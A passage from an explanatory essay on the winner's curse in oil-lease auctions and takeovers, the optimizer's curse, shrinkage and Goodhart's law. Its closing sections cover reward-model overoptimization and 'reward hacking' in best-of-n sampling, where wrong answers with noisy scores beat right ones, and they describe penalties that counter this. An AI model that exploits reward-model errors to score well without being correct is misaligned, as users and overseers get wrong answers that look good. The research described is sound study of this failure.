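*Drainage* tracts, which lie next to known deposits, offer a clearer test. A company that holds a neighboring lease knows more about the tract than its rivals do, so the rivals are especially likely to win when the tract is poor. They should therefore bid cautiously enough to avoid losing money on average. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that the less informed companies made an average profit of about zero on the drainage tracts they won. They lost money on tracts where only one or two companies bid and made it back on the others.

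Hendricks, Porter and Spady (1989), in *Random Reservation Prices and Bidding Behavior in OCS Drainage Auctions*, extended the sample to 1979. The less informed companies tended either to bid high or to stay out, as the theory predicts, because a low bid would win mainly when the informed neighbor thought the tract was worth even less. These companies were more careful than inexperienced bidders in the laboratory, who were not significantly more cautious when they faced an insider.

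In *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) estimated the number of *potential* bidders for each wildcat tract by counting how many of the 12 largest bidders had bid on or near it. Companies could plausibly estimate that number in advance because they employed scouts who watched where rivals were surveying.

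Average profits were about the same on tracts with seven or more potential bidders as on tracts with fewer. The earlier losses had appeared on tracts that received many actual bids, which nobody could count until after the sale. This supports the explanation based on bidders' uncertainty about how much competition they faced.

Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter also compared the average value of tracts that companies won with a given bid to the average value of all tracts that received that bid. The tracts won were worth less, by an average of $2.73 million on the less competitive tracts and $6.13 million on the more competitive ones, in 1982 dollars. Most large companies bid low enough to allow for this. On the more competitive tracts, they bid about a third of the average value of tracts won at that price.

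A stricter test examines whether the bids were the best possible replies to rivals' bids. Suppose a tract is worth v to a company and G(b) is the probability that every rival bids less than b. The company's expected profit is

(v − b) × G(b).

Raising the bid slightly costs the company more in the cases it would have won anyway, but also wins it a few extra tracts, each worth v − b in profit. At the best bid these effects balance, so

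v = b + G(b)/g(b),

where g(b) is the probability density of the highest rival bid at b. In a common-value auction, the extra wins come when the highest rival bid is almost equal to the company's own, so v has to be the tract's average value in those cases. The researchers calculated the right-hand side from the bids and compared it with what such tracts had actually turned out to be worth.

The two figures agreed on the more competitive tracts for bids between about $500,000 and $10 million. On the less competitive tracts, companies that bid much more than $1 million appeared to have overestimated the value. This is the reverse of the laboratory pattern, in which people overbid most in large groups. But if companies know things about the tracts that the researchers do not, the comparison can be wrong even when the companies bid correctly.

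The researchers also tested a model in which companies ignore what winning implies about a tract's value, and rejected it for both sets of tracts. Texaco was again an exception to the generally careful bidding. All of these sales preceded the 1971 paper, so the companies cannot have learned about the curse from it.

Researchers can run this test only if they know what each item turned out to be worth. In their study of the winner's curse on eBay, Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu instead assumed a particular mathematical form for the distribution of values and signals. Their estimates depend on that assumption, whereas the oil studies' results depend on how well the researchers measured each lease's value.

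Joint bids provide more indirect evidence. Until late 1975 the largest oil companies could legally bid together, which would have let them share information and avoid competing. But joint bids made up only 18.6 percent of the bids from the 12 largest bidders (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2003, *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*).

They attribute this to the companies' fear of the curse. On a doubtful tract with few competitors, that fear already leads rivals to bid low or not at all. A company with a very favorable estimate would then save little by joining a group and would have to share the profit. As this explanation predicts, joint bids were rare on tracts with fewer than five potential bidders.

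### Takeovers

In 1986 the economist Richard Roll applied the winner's curse to corporate takeovers, in which buyers often pay far more than the market price. As Thaler describes the argument, a buyer makes an offer only if it thinks the target is worth more than its market price. If that price is accurate and the merger creates no value, every buyer that makes an offer has overestimated the target's value. Roll called this the *hubris hypothesis*. It predicts that the target's shares will rise, the buyer's will fall, and their combined value will drop slightly because of the cost of the deal.

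Roll considered the stock-price evidence consistent with these predictions, and Thaler agrees that buyers seem to gain little or nothing. But the test uses stock prices to measure the companies' value, so it works only if those prices are accurate.

### Can economists rule out systematic error?

Before these later tests, many economists rejected the idea that the winner's curse occurs in real markets. In a 1987 survey, Preston McAfee and John McMillan objected that such claims came close to saying that bidders are "repeatedly surprised" by auction results, which would violate basic notions of rationality. Thaler replied in his 1988 column that economists assume rationality and have not demonstrated it. He also found it odd that theorists spend a long time solving a bidding problem and then assume that every bidder already knows the answer.

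Thaler's reply is right about the method, since assuming that bidders avoid an error does not show that they did. The laboratory results, however, cannot show that oil companies made the error. The later tests suggest that most large companies allowed for the curse, though not always by enough. Texaco's record suggests that size and experience do not always prevent large errors.

According to Kagel, the skeptics argued instead that companies complained of overbidding to get their rivals to bid less, which is what Atlantic's vice president meant by "legalized collusion."

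Yet a company would have this motive whether or not the complaint was true. Thaler points out that a company that understands the curse gains little by cutting only its own bids, so it has good reason to tell its rivals. Atlantic was already using the method for its own bids, which suggests its researchers believed what they wrote.

There is little direct evidence of collusion. If companies had agreed to hold their bids down, each could have gained by raising its own, but only five of the 18 companies in the scaling test would have done best by bidding higher. All of those bids came before the paper was published, so they cannot show whether it led companies to bid less afterwards.

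A company that bid high and lost money may have ignored the winner's curse, but it may also have been unlucky, expected higher oil prices or faced more rivals than it had reason to expect. Counting potential bidders helps test the last explanation. The others are harder to tell apart without each company's own estimates and price forecasts from before the sale, which its sealed bid doesn't reveal. Bad luck is also hard to rule out because neighboring tracts share the same geology, so one disappointing area can ruin many leases.

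## The same bias without rivals: the optimizer's curse and regressional Goodhart

If a buyer with no competitors buys every tract it studies, its overestimates and underestimates should cancel out. But if it can afford only one tract out of ten, it will pick the one with the highest estimate, and that estimate is probably too high even without rival bidders.

Smith and Winkler named this bias in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that people who take unbiased estimates at face value and pick the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average. Keith Brown had already described the problem in 1974 in revenue forecasts for investment projects, and Richard Harrison and James March had analyzed it in 1984 as "postdecision surprise."

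### Proof and size of the bias

The proof takes a few lines, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let x be an option's estimate and v its true value. Call the option with the highest estimate c, for chosen, and the option with the highest true value b, for best. Then

x(c) − v(c) ≥ x(b) − v(b),

because c's estimate is at least as high as b's, and its true value is at most as high. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of the best option. It averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and b is the best option whatever its estimate turns out to be. The error in the chosen option's estimate therefore cannot average less than zero. It averages more than zero if there is any chance that a worse option gets the highest estimate. The errors need not be independent, equally large or normally distributed.

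Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options with the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. If three projects are each worth $10 million and the errors have a standard deviation of $2 million, the best-looking project will seem to be worth about $11.7 million on average. The average overestimate rises to 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten.

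The bias is smaller when the options' true values differ more, because the best option is then more likely to be the one chosen. The 2006 paper overstated how quickly the bias shrinks as those differences grow, because of an error in a simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for three options with evenly spaced values.

| Gap between neighboring options | Average overestimate | Chance of picking the best |
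|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

*Gaps and overestimates in standard deviations of the error.*

The bias is also smaller when the options share errors. Several plans for developing one oil field may rely on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but the mistake doesn't affect which plan ranks first.

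### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a judgment about the option's likely value made without the estimate. If the values and errors are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

prior mean + α × (estimate − prior mean), where α = 1/(1 + r²),

and r is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the prior. This is *shrinkage*: it moves an estimate towards the prior mean, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier.

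Suppose two projects share a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first has an estimate of 3 and an error with a standard deviation of 2, so α is 0.2 and the estimate shrinks to 0.6. The second has an estimate of 1.5 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, so α is 0.8 and the estimate shrinks to 1.2. The second project is the better choice, although its original estimate was half as high.

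Shrinkage removes the curse because a shrunk estimate is the average of the true values that could lie behind the estimates the chooser has seen. Picking the option with the highest estimate adds no information to those estimates, so the average stays correct. If the prior is right, an estimate of 3 therefore shrinks to 0.6 whether there were two other options or two hundred. An unbiased estimate, by contrast, is right on average over the errors that might occur for a given true value, which the chooser doesn't know.

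### Does the curse change the choice?

In a 2026 blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that the problem is excessive optimism about the result, rather than bad decisions. That is right when all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, because shrinkage then keeps them in the same order. But an inflated forecast can still do harm. Gelman and two colleagues had studied plans that involve many later decisions. Someone who values such a plan by adding up the best-looking estimate at each step will overstate its total value.

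The objection fails when some estimates are noisier than others, as with the two projects above. It also fails when one option is to do nothing, since the value of doing nothing is often known. If a project costs 1 and its estimated benefit shrinks from 1.5 to 0.75, the project is not worth starting.

A reader's comment on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gives a good example with ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with a number. The first is marked 50, which is its exact count. Each of the other numbers is the box's count plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those nine boxes are marked 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine contain 45 coins.

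A careful chooser could have suspected this. The nine numbers have a standard deviation of about 8.5, and the dice alone would produce about 8.2. There is little sign that the boxes differ, so the best guess for each is close to the average of the nine numbers, 48.6. The best guess for the box marked 60 is about 49, so the exact 50 is the better choice.

### When the prior is doubtful

The chooser in that example got a prior from the estimates themselves. Smith and Winkler similarly suggest a *hierarchical* prior for people who are unsure of the prior mean. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), this prior shrinks each estimate towards a mixture of the chooser's initial guess and the average of all the estimates.

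A wrong prior leaves some of the bias in place or overcorrects for it. Suppose the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, but the chooser thinks the values have a standard deviation of 2. An estimate of 3 should shrink to 1.5, but the chooser shrinks it only to 2.4. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that choosers typically shrink too little, because people who know little about the options tend to choose too wide a prior.

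*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic, since not all uncertainty fits into precise probabilities. This is a fair warning against trusting the corrected figures too much, but it's a weak argument for taking the uncorrected estimates at face value. Doing that gives the same answer as using an infinitely wide prior, which few people would defend.

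Ben-Haim proposes a method that needs no prior. The chooser sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the option whose estimate could be off by the most standard deviations with the result still meeting that minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, the project with the estimate of 3 can tolerate an error of 1.25 standard deviations and the project with the estimate of 1.5 can tolerate 2, so the second is safer. With any minimum above 1, the first is safer. The chooser has to judge what result is good enough instead of which values are likely, which may be easier, but the method doesn't provide an unbiased forecast.

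A second, independent set of estimates avoids much of the problem. If the chooser picks an option using the first set and predicts its value using the second, the prediction is unbiased because the errors in the second set did not influence the choice.

### Why bidders need more than shrinkage

Unlike a lone chooser, who has seen every estimate that decides the choice, a bidder has seen only their own signal and learns from winning that their rivals' signals were probably lower. Kagel calls this an adverse selection effect. Even bidders who shrink their own signals perfectly can suffer the winner's curse unless they also condition on winning.

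Suppose the value of a tract has a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, measured in millions of dollars above or below the average tract. Each company's signal has an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. A company with a signal of 2 correctly shrinks it to an estimate of 1. But if all companies use the same bidding rule and this company outbids one rival, the tract is worth only 0.85 on average. If it outbids three rivals, the tract is worth 0.66 on average. A company that bid 0.8, expecting a margin of 0.2, would on average make a small profit against one rival and lose money against three.

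In the earlier example with uniform signals, the value could lie anywhere in a wide range, so shrinkage has no effect and the whole correction comes from conditioning on winning.

A bidder has to make a larger correction for each additional rival, but adding options doesn't change how far a lone chooser with a reliable prior should shrink each estimate. The bidder's mistake is also more likely to cost money, because a bidder in a first-price auction who overestimates a tract bids more and pays more. A lone chooser who overestimates a project may be disappointed without paying any more for it.

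If all the companies published their signals before the sale, this difference would disappear. Each company could combine the signals into one estimate and would learn nothing more about the tract from winning.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern in past data tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to control the economy. People now apply Goodhart's law to almost any *proxy*, a measure used for selection in place of the quantity one cares about. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguished four ways proxies fail, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more formally.

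In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Suppose the value and the error are independent standard normal variables. The highest proxy among 100 options averages about 3.55. Because the value and the error vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, so the chosen option is worth about 1.77. This is much better than a random option, which averages 0, but worse than the best of the 100, which averages about 2.51. With 10,000 options, the highest proxy averages about 5.45 and the chosen option's value about 2.72, so more selection increases both the benefit and the overestimate.

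Manheim and Garrabrant describe Goodhart effects as a collapse in the relationship between a proxy and a goal. That relationship holds in this example, since an extra point on the proxy is always worth half a point of value on average. Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart the most benign of the four forms and still advises choosing the option with the highest proxy. That advice is sound when the proxies are equally noisy, but when they aren't, it can lead to the wrong choice, such as the box marked 60.

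Garrabrant lists both the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse as examples of regressional Goodhart. The description fits the optimizer's curse well. It also fits an auction seen from outside, because the sale selects the highest of several noisy signals. But it leaves out a difficulty particular to the bidder, who must allow for signals that only the rivals have seen.

The other three forms involve more than random noise:

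- *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when extreme values of the proxy arise in unusual conditions. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, like a person who practices basketball in order to grow taller because good players tend to be tall.
- *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when people with other aims manipulate the proxy because they know that someone is using it to select.

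An oil company could create the adversarial form by cutting its bids. If geologists want to win a tract and know that management will bid only 30 percent of their estimate, they can triple the estimate and undo most of the cut. A discount based on the geologists' past accuracy then no longer corrects their errors, because the errors are deliberate. Garrabrant considers the adversarial form the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, which makes the winner's curse only loosely related to what Goodhart had in mind.

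### Heavy-tailed errors

Even purely random error can cancel the benefit of selection if very large errors are common enough. With normal distributions, an option that scores 10 most likely combines a value near 5 with an error near 5, because two fairly large deviations are much more likely than one enormous one. If the errors instead follow a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme results are far more common, the high score more likely comes from a single enormous error.

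Suppose the value is still standard normal, but the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. About one error in a thousand exceeds 10, while a value above 10 practically never occurs. Options that score more than 10 are therefore worth only about 0.3 on average, and those that score more than 100 are worth about 0.03. Selecting moderately high scores still gives better results than choosing at random, but selecting extreme scores gives almost no improvement because those scores are almost entirely error.

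Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the error is independent of the value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, then as the required score rises, the average value of the options that pass falls back to that of an option picked at random. If the error's tail is light enough, the average value instead rises without limit, provided the value has no upper bound.

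They were interested in *reward models*, neural networks that score a language model's answers, usually after training on human preferences. They examined the scores from two reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. That is mildly reassuring, but they also thought the errors in real reward models were probably not independent of the answers' quality.

### Choosing the best of many answers

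Reward models make it easy to select very strongly on a proxy. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this kind of selection in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained others to imitate it. As they selected more strongly on the imitations' scores, the fixed model's scores for the selected answers rose at first and then fell.

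*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) attributes this pattern to the winner's curse and cites the 1971 oil-lease paper. The optimizer's curse is a closer match because whoever runs the selection can see all the scores.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the decline with a small language model. On grade-school math problems, its accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent when the reward model chose from 512 answers. On harder and more varied reasoning questions, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent.

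Regressional Goodhart with independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain these declines, because accuracy would keep rising as n grew. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, propose that wrong answers have more variable scores. The highest of n normally distributed scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, the best-scoring wrong answer catches up when n is about

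exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

For example, if right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, this happens at about 260 answers. Across 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, Yano and colleagues found that right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. In those cases, the wrong answers are like the noisy boxes of coins, except that the noisy scores aren't labeled.

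Yu and colleagues tried to supply that label. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers, treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual, and subtracted a penalty from its score. Like shrinkage, this penalty lowers uncertain estimates the most, although it doesn't calculate an expected value. On the math problems, accuracy peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent with 512 answers.

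The penalty worked less well on the varied reasoning questions, where accuracy still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 percent. The second network had trained only on math problems, but the reward model seems to have been the bigger problem. When Yu and colleagues ignored its scores and picked the answer with the smallest penalty, accuracy with 512 answers was 22.1 percent.
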